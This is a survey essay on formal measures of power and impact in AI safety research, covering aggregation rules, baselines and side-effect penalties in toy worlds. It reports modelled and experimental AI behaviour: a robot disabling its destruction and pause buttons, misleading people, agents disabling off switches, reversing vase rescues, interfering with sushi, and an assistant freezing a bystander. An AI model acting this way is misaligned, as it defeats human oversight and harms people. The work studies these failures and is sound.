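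So a list of what someone owns is a poor substitute for a list of what she can achieve. According to Dowding, the political theorist Peter Morriss calls the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Morriss also distinguishes ability from *ableness*, which requires the opportunity as well as the skill. The candidate has the ability to sign her name before the election, but she is able to sign a bill into law only when she is in office. The goal counts in the invented world measure ableness. They cover what she could do, whether or not she does it, which fits the idea of power as a disposition discussed by Morriss and Pansardi in *Power*.

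In *Power and Luck* (2012), an essay on his website, the political theorist Steven Lukes asks whether people who disagree about the legitimacy of the powerful could still share one analysis of who has power. Counting goals might provide such an analysis, though somebody would still have to choose the goals. Lukes is best known for arguing that power can also work by shaping what people want. Citizens who have learned to want only what their ruler allows may get everything they want. A measure based on their present wishes would then show no loss, but one based on a wide range of possible goals would still show one.

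### How much an outcome depends on one player

In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2003) propose a way to quantify one person's influence on a decision. They compare the actual outcome with a *shadow outcome*, the one that would have followed if that person had acted or wanted differently. The more the two outcomes differ, the more power the person has over that decision.

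This differs from asking how often people get what they want. Napel and Widgrén imagine a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother starts coming along. He has no say, but his tastes resemble the leader's, so on average he likes the chosen activity better than the boys who can vote do. An index based on the distance between outcomes and preferences would rank him above them, even though he is successful without having any power.

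In another of their examples, three voters choose a number between 0 and 1 by majority rule, and the middle voter's preferred number wins. Suppose two voters want 0.3 and 0.6. If the third wants 0.5, the result is 0.5, and if she changed her mind to 0.51, the result would be 0.51. The outcome moves as much as her preference does, so her power is 1. If she wants 0.2, the result is 0.3, and a small change in her preference wouldn't affect it, so her power is 0.

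She has the same vote in both cases, and could get any result from 0.3 to 0.6 if she wanted it. That range describes her power, while how the result responds to a small change is closer to her influence. Napel and Widgrén allow for both small and large changes and don't settle on one.

Averaging over possible preferences makes it possible to compare the influence of different roles before anyone knows the actual preferences. Suppose a policy is represented by a number, and an agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to five voters. The offer needs four votes, and the policy stays at 0 if it fails. A voter who wants 0.2 will accept anything up to 0.4, which is as far from 0.2 as 0 is. The setter can ignore the voter with the lowest preference, so the second-lowest preference limits the offer. If all preferences are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a small shift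 in the setter's preference moves the outcome by an average of 0.625 times that shift, compared with 0.15 times for a given voter. A voter who became the agenda setter, with someone else taking her old seat, would therefore have about four times as much effect on policy as before.

This gives a defensible figure for what an office adds. But the figure depends on a scale for outcomes, so the designer has to choose features and weights, just as they would to measure the distance between states. The figure is also 0.625 for a setter who controls a policy that nobody cares about.

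### One candidate and a hundred citizens

To see how other people change the verdict on the oath, we add 100 citizens to the invented world. Like the candidate, each citizen can achieve 4 goals before anything happens. If the officeholder obeys the law, they can still achieve all 4. If she breaks it, they can each achieve only 2. We assume for simplicity that everyone survives a nuclear war, after which each person can achieve 1. The last column adds up everyone's changes in power, measured in bits as before.

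| Event | Candidate's goals | Each citizen's goals | Total change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath, law-bound officeholder | 4 → 16 | 4 → 4 | +2 |
| Oath, lawless officeholder | 4 → 16 | 4 → 2 | −98 |
| Nuclear war | 4 → 1 | 4 → 1 | −202 |

The candidate gains 2 bits from either oath. For the group, the first oath has about a hundredth of the war's impact, and the second has nearly half. So the candidate and a citizen can disagree about how large an oath's impact is, and each can be right about their own life.

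Citizens under a lawless officeholder can achieve only 2 goals whatever she decides. If she is kind and leaves everyone alone, they can achieve 4. Most people would rather not depend on a ruler's mood, which is a reason to use the lower figure.

When the bits are added up, one person's gain can cancel other people's losses. Suppose the lawless officeholder controls 102 independent yes-or-no decisions and cares about every combination. She has 102 bits of power, 100 more than before. The citizens have lost 100 bits between them, so the total change is 0, even though 100 people have each lost half of their options. Ignoring whether each change is a gain or a loss would give 200, but a reform that gave 200 people an extra bit each would also score 200.

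The choice of unit affects how easily one person's gains cancel other people's losses. In the original model, the candidate gains 12 goals. Counted in goals, this offsets the losses of 6 citizens who lose 2 goals each. Counted in bits, it offsets the losses of only 2 of them. A logarithmic unit such as bits gives people with few options some protection, but the example of the officeholder with 102 decisions shows that it doesn't protect them from somebody with enormous power.

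Dividing by the number of people gives average changes of +0.02, −0.97 and −2 bits. Averaging keeps the three events in the same order, but it gives a war the same score in a village as in a large country. A designer who wants larger wars to count for more needs the total change.

### Favouring the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power by a rule that gives the most weight to those who have least:

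P = −log₂ of the sum over all people h of 2^(−ξ × I_h)

I_h is the power of person h in bits, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours people with less power. With ξ = 1, someone who can be sure of achieving any one of k goals adds 1/k to the sum. The sum is therefore a kind of total powerlessness, and P falls as the sum rises.

In the invented world, the sum starts at 101/4, or 25.25. The law-bound oath reduces it slightly, to 25.06, because the candidate's share falls from 1/4 to 1/16. The lawless oath raises it to 50.06, and the war raises it to 101. P changes by about +0.01 for the law-bound oath, about −0.99 for the lawless oath and exactly −2 for the war. These changes are on a different scale from the total in bits, so only the ratios are comparable. The war's impact was 101 times as large as the law-bound oath's under simple addition, and is now about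 186 times as large.

The officeholder with 102 decisions can no longer make up for what the citizens lost. Her contribution to the sum can fall from 1/16 to almost nothing, but the citizens still contribute 50, so P still changes by about −0.99. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly to get this result, and one of their conditions is that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave P unchanged.

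Heitzig and Potham (2025) also want to protect a person's last choice. If ξ = 1 and two people have two options each, taking one option from the first person lowers P however many options the second gains. They also give exchange rates for people with more options. If someone with a large number of options, k, loses one, another person with k options must gain two to make up for it, or a person with 2k must gain five.

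The protection covers only trades with one other person. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is 1.5. If the first loses an option while the others rise to five each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, and P goes up. Heitzig and Potham prove that the gains of k others who start with two options each cannot outweigh the loss of a person's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one citizen from the other 100 people in the invented world would require a ξ of at least 6.66. At that value, almost nothing would matter except the condition of the worst-off. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even their milder requirements may look extreme.

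Power also has to be combined over time. Suppose two people take turns over two periods, so that in each period one has 1 bit of power and the other has 2. In an alternative plan, both have 1 bit in the first period and 2 in the second. The total is 6 bits either way. Powerlessness, summed across the two people, is 0.75 in each period if they take turns, but 1 and then 0.5 under the alternative. Heitzig and Potham apply an exponent greater than 1 to each period's sum before adding, which makes a bad period count for more, so they favour taking turns. They treat uncertainty with similar caution, and they discount distant periods.

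### What a machine would do with such a rule

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how a robot would behave if it tended to choose actions that increased people's long-term power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu picks the option she wants about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. A robot that maximised the number of options would offer as many as it could. Theirs would offer about 19, because beyond that the harm from extra errors would outweigh the benefit of extra choice. With 19 options, she would get what she wants roughly half the time.

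The robot would also ask people to confirm irreversible orders. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and the robot obeys at once, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89, including a small discount for delay. One confirmation raises this to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly because it adds more waiting and further mistakes.

Other predictions are less reassuring. In most versions of one model, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If it expects its help to be valuable enough, it may disable the pause button as well. This happens because the model counts the robot's help as part of people's power. People's control over the robot therefore depends on how accurately it estimates its own usefulness. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot could mislead people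 about one another if false beliefs made them cooperate better, and that it could gain more power than the people it helps, for example through research that only it can understand.

These are either results for very small models or conjectures based on them. The 2025 paper also includes a training experiment with a robot and a person in a grid of cells. The person was stuck behind a locked door, and the robot had no information about where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that a machine can learn to help someone from a measure of power alone, but it included only one person, so it could not test any rule for combining different people's power.

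### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant that serves only one person affects another. They built five-by-five grid worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal cell and got a new goal on reaching it. Boxes could block their way, and the assistant could move boxes.

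The researchers trained two kinds of assistant. One tried to increase the user's empowerment, defined here as the information that the user's actions carry about where she will be three steps later. The other inferred the user's goal and tried to help her reach it. Neither got any reward for what happened to the bystander. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment over an episode with what it would have been beside an assistant that moved at random, and counted any shortfall as disempowerment. They used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities.

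| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, assistant trained on user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, assistant trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the last row, the assistant could hold the bystander still for three steps. This more capable assistant did more damage when it was trying to help the user reach a goal, but less when it was trying to increase the user's empowerment. The goal-directed assistant froze the bystander repeatedly, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated his movements as noise to be removed. The other assistant gained little from freezing him because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that he moved randomly.

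Rates of 43% to 61% are weak evidence that helping one person tends to harm another, because any fall counted, however small, and an assistant whose effect on the bystander was pure chance would score about 50%. The 96% rate is strong evidence of this for that assistant in that setting. Because the comparison was with a random assistant, the bystander could also count as worse off when the trained assistant took nothing from him. In one layout, he started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was, while a random assistant would sometimes have let him out.

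A measure based only on which states can still come about would miss some of the harm. Suppose a lift visits every floor in turn, whatever button a passenger presses. The passenger can still reach every floor, but his choice of button no longer affects where the lift goes. Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's own contribution to where he ended up, so their measure could detect this kind of loss.

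Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment, unweighted as in the example of the candidate and the citizens. They tested it on 110 layouts in which people needed a key to enter their goals. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander collected more reward and the user less. Anyone selling such an assistant would have to tell the user that it will sometimes put the other person's interests first. Yang and colleagues found no neutral way to set the weights.

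### A trusted adviser

An adviser can reduce what another person controls without having formal authority or taking physical action. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and after a year she can no longer find the way alone, though her goals have not changed.

In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice in a fraction ε (epsilon) of her decisions and acts on her own plan in the rest. Her power is the value she can guarantee for each goal, which is the value of her best plan if the adviser sends the messages that are worst for that goal. Oberman proves that this guarantee never rises as ε grows, whatever the goal, provided that the adviser can recommend anything she might have done by herself. An adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less, by recommending on the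 extra occasions what she was going to do anyway, so a hostile adviser with more influence can do at least as much harm.

In his simplest case, a person chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0, and the adviser recommends the easy one. She can guarantee 1 − ε per day. Suppose the officeholder with 16 goals follows advice half the time, and bad advice would defeat her goal when she does. She can then guarantee each goal with probability 1/2. By Heitzig and Potham's formula for one person's power, with ζ = 2, she has log₂(16 × (1/2)²) = 2 bits, the same as before she took office.

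Reliance can also grow as she uses the adviser:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, a person who began with no reliance follows the advice half the time after 69 messages. If δ is also 0.01, reliance levels off at one half. No single message makes much difference, so someone checking messages one at a time could easily miss the change.

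If rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, the guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this limit is 100ε. The maximum total discounted reward is then 10, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 0.1.

Measuring influence by what a person can guarantee is pessimistic. The driver with good directions probably arrives sooner than she used to, so a measure of what she is likely to achieve would show a gain. Oberman allows for this by crediting a helpful adviser when he calculates a person's total loss. Citizens under a kind but lawless officeholder similarly do well but cannot count on it. Oberman leaves out the decline of a person's own skills and changes in what she wants, which Lukes would examine. He also assumes that she either obeys or ignores the advice, but a driver could infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and pick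 a third route, using the adviser without giving up control.

### When a machine's power can stand in for ours

All of these measures require a model of what people can do. Measuring what the machine can do would be much easier, and attainable utility preservation penalises changes in that. In an episode of AXRP with Turner, Daniel Filan asked why this should work. If a robot breaks his vase, the harm seems to be that he can no longer put the vase on his table, and the robot's own lost options seem irrelevant.

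Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the answer, because designers know a robot's possible actions but have no good list of a person's. His other reason was that if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they really want, there is a limit to how badly they can end up. Filan added that the robot's abilities are close to ours if we control it and act mainly through it, and Turner accepted that his method depends on some control of this kind.

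If the robot locks the owner out of the room and leaves the vase on the table, it can still do as well as before on every goal involving the vase. The owner loses little if she can order the robot to bring her the vase, but if it ignores her, she loses everything she could do with the vase, and the robot's power does not reflect that loss. The bystander in the grid world is like the ignored owner because he can't give the assistant orders, so the assistant's power is at best a proxy for the user's power rather than his.

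The machine must also be able to do the kinds of things people care about, to roughly the same degree as people can. Turner's example of a mismatch is a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person. A robot that works in the dark would lose almost nothing if the lights in a house failed for good, even though the people living there would lose a lot.

A gain in the machine's power differs from a loss because it may come at people's expense or benefit them too. Filan pointed out that someone who invents the computer and sells it increases both his own power and his customers'. In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos studied games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. If each player's power is the highest payoff she could get against the others' current strategies, the players' powers add up to at least that amount, and to exactly that amount only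 when no player could do better by changing her own strategy alone.

For example, two players each show heads or tails, and one gets a point if the coins match while the other gets it if they differ. If both always show heads, each could be sure of the point with the right reply, so their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, each can expect half a point, so the sum is 1. Once both play well, neither can gain power without the other losing some. *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* reports a partial result that power is not scarce at the opposite extreme, in games where everyone gets the same payoff.

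Filan found it odd that people count as powerful because everyone plays badly, and the result doesn't cover his inventor, who gives people new things to do. Turner had no formal account of such cases. He expected the real world to be fairly competitive, since power is useful for almost any goal and people have already taken most of the easy ways to get it. A machine that tried to gain a lot of power would then probably have to take much of it from people. If he is right, a large rise in a machine's power is a reasonable warning sign even when nobody can measure what people have lost. We learn much less when a machine's power stays level, since it could still have reduced people's power by locking doors.

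## Choosing the baseline for comparison

If impact is a change in what an agent can achieve, anyone measuring it must decide what the change is from. Researchers have mostly considered four baselines:

- The *previous state* is the world as it was before, either a moment ago or when the agent began its task.
- *Never having acted* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
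- *Stepwise inaction* is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this moment on, given everything it has already done.
- *Expectation* is what the affected person thought would happen.

### When a politician gains power

The candidate in the invented world can achieve a quarter of her goals out of office and all of them in office. If she has an even chance of winning on the eve of the election, her expected attainable utility is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Winning raises it by 0.375 and losing lowers it by the same amount, even though after a defeat she can do exactly what she could do before the campaign. If nothing can stop the handover after she wins, the swearing-in adds nothing, because her expected attainable utility has included it since the votes came in.

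The earlier figure of 0.75 for the oath compared being in office with being out of it, and ignored her chances of winning. That comparison concerns her *realised* power, which jumps on the day of the oath because she cannot sign a bill before then. Her *expected* power jumps on election night. A clerk deciding whether her signature is valid needs to know her realised power, while a lobbyist choosing whom to invite to dinner will consider her expected power.

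The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of the oath and the war. Measured against what she could already do, the oath had four times as much impact on the candidate as the war. But a war on the eve of the election would have more impact than winning if the baseline is what she expected to be able to do, because it would also destroy her chance of office. Her expected attainable utility would fall from 0.625 to about 0.06, a loss of 0.56, whereas winning would raise it by 0.375.

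Rob Miles's question about the box, asked after Turner's 2020 talk, depends on the same distinction between expected and realised power. If a prisoner is certain that her escape plan will work, her expected power is already high, so walking out doesn't raise it. Her realised power stays low until she is outside. Turner's answer concerned expected power and relied on conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability which says that someone with consistent beliefs can't expect her own estimate to rise on average. If she did, she would already have raised it. Suppose a poll lifts the candidate's chance of winning to 80% and her expected attainable utility to 0.85. Winning would then add 0.15 and losing would subtract 0.60, and these changes cancel out exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

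Realised power avoids this result, but someone must decide how long a plan can take and still count as something the prisoner can do now. Discounting the future applies this time limit gradually. The more steeply a measure discounts, the less an escape that takes months adds to her power today.

Expected power also depends on what a person knows. In a comment on *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner imagined someone in a maze whose only goal is to reach a certain tile. If she can no longer get there, she has suffered a huge setback, but she feels it only once she understands the maze well enough to realise what happened. Similarly, if a rival has secretly rigged the count, the candidate has already lost the election but will feel the loss only when she finds out.

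### The perfect-foresight objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related problem on the Future of Life Institute's (2020) podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. He thought attainable utility across many goals was a fairly good definition of power, but said that such power would never change for someone with extremely good beliefs, because nothing would surprise her. He later decided that he had confused this power with impact as Turner defined it, which refers only to the goals a person actually has. His objection applies to impact, but someone with perfect foresight can still lose power averaged over many goals, for example by doing something irreversible.

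Ignoring discounting, the value of a state under the best policy is the next reward plus the value of the state that follows, so V\*(s) = R + V\*(s′). The change in value, V\*(s′) − V\*(s), is therefore −R. Suppose someone knows that she will receive a reward of 1 on each of the next ten days. Her attainable utility falls from 10 to 9 after the first day, but she has lost nothing, because she has already received the missing 1. If past rewards count too, her total stays at 10 throughout, and an agent that plans perfectly in a predictable world is never impacted by anything. Shah concluded that it made no sense to penalise impact in this form, and became slightly more pessimistic about impact penalties in general.

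The argument works only if the world is predictable. As Turner pointed out, even an omniscient agent may face chance events, such as a coin flip, that can raise or lower her prospects.

Krakovna replied that Shah had refuted only one version of the idea. The phrase "change in my ability to get what I want" leaves open what one compares with, and whether gains and losses count alike. Shah had used the previous state and kept the sign of the difference. One could instead compare an action with doing nothing and drop the sign:

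impact of a in s = |V(s, a) − V(s, ∅)|

Here V is the affected person's value, and a and ∅ are actions someone else might take. In Krakovna's example, she rides a crowded bus where one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. The total impact on her is the change from before she boarded. The thief's share is the difference between the actual ride and the same ride with the thief doing nothing and the other passenger still stepping on her foot. That difference is the loss of her wallet, and it would be the same even if she had foreseen the theft in every detail.

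Shah answered that the natural comparison, if there is one, is with what she expected the thief to do. On the bus this gives the same result, since people do not usually expect a particular stranger to rob them, but on the road the result differs. Stepwise inaction compares other people's driving with all of them going comatose at the wheel, which would cause crashes and a huge traffic jam. By that measure, every driver who merely keeps driving has an enormous impact on everyone nearby. But people expect other drivers to drive normally, and compared with that expectation, normal driving has almost no impact and passing out at the wheel has a lot.

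Krakovna suggested a baseline in which the other drivers had never left their garages. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so a motorist would constantly be impacted by not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. He also asked when the inaction should begin. A machine in training has a first step, but a person has no obvious equivalent.

Expectation is also hard to define. Krakovna noted that a person can have conflicting views about what they expected. For example, when a friend's behaviour surprises her, she may also feel that she should have expected it.

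Shah and Krakovna ended fairly close together. Shah still held that nothing could feel impactful to a person with perfect beliefs. But Krakovna persuaded him to give intuitions from *Reframing Impact* less weight when thinking about penalties, because it takes the view of someone to whom things happen, while a penalty concerns what a machine does to others. He had no firm opinion on which baseline would prevent catastrophes, though he thought the drivers counted against stepwise inaction. Krakovna accepted that expectation was a good guide to what feels impactful, and that stepwise inaction was probably not the final answer for penalties. Turner agreed with Shah's reading of the theory, as a theory of when people feel impacted.

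Expectation is a suitable baseline for describing how news feels, because good news, bad news and relief all depend on what people expected. It is less useful for ranking events by their impact. Suppose a family has known for a year that the council will demolish their house on Friday. They learn nothing new on Friday, but most people would still call the demolition a big deal, because they compare it with the house left standing. A full description of impact therefore needs a comparison with what people expected, to capture how news feels to them, and a comparison with the event not happening, to capture how much difference it makes to their lives.

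What people expect would be a poor baseline for constraining a machine. If a household got used to a robot that breaks something every week, the next breakage would be expected and so would not count as impact.

### Sushi, a vase and an open door

In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to walk to a goal somewhere else. If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a loss of options, and the agent prevents the loss by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to touch the dish, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

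Their follow-up paper on future tasks includes an example in which the dish is either full or empty. The agent can let the customer empty it in one step, but nobody can refill it. The agent earns a bonus for staying able to do a later task, which is equally likely to need a full dish or an empty one. With γ = 0.9, the total bonus is 0.95 if the agent guards the dish forever and about 0.55 if it does nothing. To remove this incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues introduce a hypothetical reference agent that starts from the do-nothing world. The real agent gets no credit for a future task until the reference agent could have finished it as well. Guarding the dish is then worth 0.50, while doing nothing is still worth about 0.55. They prove that in a world without chance, no behaviour earns a larger bonus than doing nothing.

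A baseline in which the agent never acted fails when a vase is on a conveyor belt. The vase will break if it reaches the end, so the designer rewards the agent for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counts as a deviation from the baseline. Once the agent has collected its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*. When Daniel Filan interviewed Turner on AXRP, he gave the example of a machine that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have.

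Stepwise inaction removes this incentive, since doing nothing after the rescue leaves the vase safe. But in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will be broken when it lands even if the agent does nothing after dropping it. Designers usually correct for this with *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the agent taking its next action and then doing nothing more, and compare the result with a simulation in which it does nothing at all.

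Rollouts do not solve the open-door problem, another example from the paper on future tasks. An agent has to open its front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The table gives the total penalty if a change in what happens to the vase counts as 1 and nothing else counts.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
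| Never having acted | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | 1 | 2 |

Under stepwise inaction, the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Closing the door does not cancel the penalty. If gains count as well, closing the door adds another penalty of 1, because the vase would otherwise have broken.

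In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. By default, it then continues at a constant speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian, and stepwise inaction gives it no reason to brake. In the comments, adamShimi suggested comparing both outcomes with the present moment, since killing someone is a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this baseline but noted that it would encourage an agent to resist being shut down. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting people switch it off would count as a large loss.

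### Which effects an agent should undo

Whether offsetting an effect is good depends on whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, but it took the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking. The inaction baselines do not distinguish between these cases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended never having acted as the baseline, and relied on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing the task's results. If the designer rewards the agent for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, the agent no longer gains by putting it back. One-off rewards cause trouble in any case. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version of the vase world, the agent kept putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again.

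Lindner and colleagues found three problems with this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful side effects of finishing the task. Many tasks have no single point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues suggested drawing a causal graph and forbidding the agent to undo whatever follows from reaching its goal, while leaving it free to undo anything else. This would handle both the door and the vase, but it requires a clear goal and a correct graph. It might also stop the agent from undoing some harmful consequences of success. Krakovna discussed a machine that builds a nuclear power plant. Completing the plant causes pollution, which people would want the machine to clean up.

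Another option is to restart the do-nothing comparison whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline, while the closed front door stays in the baseline until the agent has done its shopping. Krakovna called this a bit hacky on AXRP in May 2021. By then she no longer thought stepwise inaction was the right choice, but she didn't have a good answer for what should replace it.

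Whether an agent should undo an effect also depends on how long ago the effect occurred. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. If an agent's actions accidentally helped a politician win office, it should not try to unseat her two years later. They think it may be reasonable to compare with inaction over a limited period, which would encourage the agent to close a door it recently opened but not to overturn the result of an old election.

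### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing is not safe for a machine driving a car on a highway. Starting the comparison earlier does not help if the machine took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise inaction baseline would not penalise a car on a winding road for spilling coffee inside, because doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash.

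Krakovna and colleagues disagree that a baseline has to be safe. In their view, it represents what happens by default and serves to filter out events that the agent did not cause. If someone dies while the agent does nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is reasonable for a robot standing in a corner but much less so for the car, because a driver who lets go of the wheel is responsible for the crash.

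A designer could replace doing nothing with a better default, but one that works everywhere is hard to find. In some environments every move closes off an option, so there is no do-nothing action. Turner suggested to Filan that in limited settings the default could be whatever maximises the agent's power. An agent compared with that default would avoid pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck. But Filan pointed out that in the real world, maximising power would mean accumulating resources, and proposed maintaining power instead. Turner thought that was probably better, though either policy would take the customer's sushi. In the comments on Vika's post, he also suggested training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens.

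Chance events complicate the choice further. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. An agent should not stop the visitor from breaking the vase, nor break it when the visitor wouldn't have. If the agent compares the actual outcome with the average do-nothing outcome, in which 0.9 vases survive, it incurs a penalty of 0.9 whenever the visitor breaks the vase, and so has a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare each outcome with what would have happened on that same occasion if the agent had done nothing. This is easy in a simulation, where a designer can replay the same random numbers, but they don't know how to do it outside one.

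In chaotic environments, Lindner and colleagues instead favour comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. If the agent forecasts a 90% chance of an intact vase both with and without its planned actions, it incurs no penalty and has no reason to interfere. But the forecast would also be the same if the agent planned to stop every visitor and smash the vase itself one time in ten.

Of the four baselines, the one in which the agent never acted seems best for a task that has a clear beginning and can safely be left undone. It gives the right answer in the sushi and door examples, and a designer can often deal with the vase by rewarding the result. It takes more work to compute, because the world without the agent has to be simulated for as long as the agent has been running. Where stopping is dangerous, the penalty will only be as good as the default that someone has to specify,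 such as pulling over slowly.

### Should gains count?

A description of impact has to include gains. Finding $100 is a big deal for much the same reason that losing it is. If only losses counted, the oath would have no impact on the candidate.

Whether a penalty should count gains as well as losses depends on whose abilities it measures. If a designer could measure what people can achieve, penalising gains would discourage the AI from helping them. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI running a chemical plant might discover a costless way to capture carbon dioxide. The AI should use it, but a penalty on all change would discourage it from doing so.

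If the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, there is a strong reason to count gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the agent could disable its off switch. When the baseline was the agent never having acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. An agent that does nothing gets switched off, so staying on counts as a gain, which a penalty on losses ignores. The result did not carry over to another test world, where an interrupted agent got stuck instead of ending its run.

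Gains in some abilities should not cancel losses in others. Suppose the candidate's new office puts 12 goals within reach but takes away her private life. The net gain of 11 goals hides the loss. Counting each goal separately gives an impact of 1 if only losses count and 13 if gains count too. Penalizing a fall in empowerment also lets gains offset losses, as Krakovna and colleagues show with an agent that swaps one object for another. If the agent destroys a vase but saves a dish of sushi, the number of states it can reach may stay the same, in which case it incurs no penalty for the vase.

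Penalties on gains are also easier to evade. An agent can get around a limit on increases in power by building a second machine, but according to Naiff and Goel, this doesn't work against a penalty for losing abilities.

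## Harms that a measure of power misses

Suppose the candidate, now in office, develops a constant pain that leaves her as capable as before. All 16 of her goals stay within reach, so her power doesn't change, whichever baseline we use. But she would probably consider the pain a bigger deal than losing several of those goals.

We could add freedom from pain to her list of goals. She then loses 1 goal out of 17, or 0.09 bits, the same as if she had lost any other goal. Describing her outcomes more fully doesn't help either. She could once sign a bill without pain and can now sign it only in pain. But she still has 16 outcomes, and a goal drawn at random is as likely to favour the painful version as the painless one.

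Severe pain makes it hard to work or think, and a measure of power based on realistic behaviour would register that loss of ability but not the pain itself. If a drug stopped a patient's pain completely but left her too drowsy to pursue three of her goals, the measure would count the drug as a loss, even if she had begged for it.

Attainable utility does better if it uses the actual goals of the person in pain. If she badly wants the pain to stop, her prospects are much worse by her own standards. Pain is then mostly value impact, and measuring it requires knowing how much she minds it. Rafael Harth, commenting on TurnTrout's post about world states, suspected that nobody can quantify impact properly without first formalising qualia, the felt qualities of experience. That seems too demanding for an adult who can tell us what she would give up to be rid of the pain, because her preferences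 can stand in for the feeling, but he may be right about creatures that can't tell us.

The measured impact also depends on when prospects are compared. If an hour of torture leaves no injury or memory, the victim's prospects are the same afterward as they were before, so comparing the two gives an impact of zero. The measure registers the torture only if it compares her prospects as the torture begins with what they would have been without it.

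The same post lists events that feel like big deals although no object turns into another. Some, such as losing one's keys or being locked in a room, plainly remove options. Swallowing a pill that makes a person think murder is acceptable removes none, and the person may do very well by her new goals. Attainable utility can explain why taking the pill is a disaster, but only if we judge her future by her old goals and predict how she will now behave.

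### Infants and animals

A newborn can bring about very little, so she has little power to lose. A measure that counts only present options would therefore rank a serious injury to her below a minor setback to a government minister. The best reply is to count the abilities she will have later. Even if the measure discounts the future by 5% a year, her abilities at age 20 have a weight of 0.36, so an injury that will stop her walking still has a large effect on the measure. This doesn't cover an infant with a fatal illness, who will never have those abilities but can still suffer.

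A measure of power misses some harms to animals that never learn to plan. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, cites Aristotle's view that the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. The measure still has some use for them, since a hen in a cage too small to turn round in has lost options. But it would miss the fear of a hen that hears a fox outside her secure coop every night.

Rules that favour the least powerful don't protect these creatures either. A creature whose power is already at the bottom of the scale can't lose any more, so the measure won't register an injury to it, however much weight the rule gives it.

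### The dead and the unborn

So far, everyone in the invented world has survived the war with one achievable goal, which is worth 0 bits. If the dead also count as having 0 bits, a war that kills everyone has no more impact than one that everyone survives in this state. If we take the logarithm of zero goals literally, each death is an infinite loss that outweighs anything that happens to the living. Leaving the dead out of the average is even worse. If 50 survivors have 1 bit each and 50 have none, killing the second group doubles the average from 0.5 bits to 1.

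The share of achievable goals avoids these results, since a survivor who dies goes from 1/16 to 0. But this measure counts her death as a third as big as the war's earlier effect on her, when she lost 3 goals, and she may well consider her death a greater harm than that.

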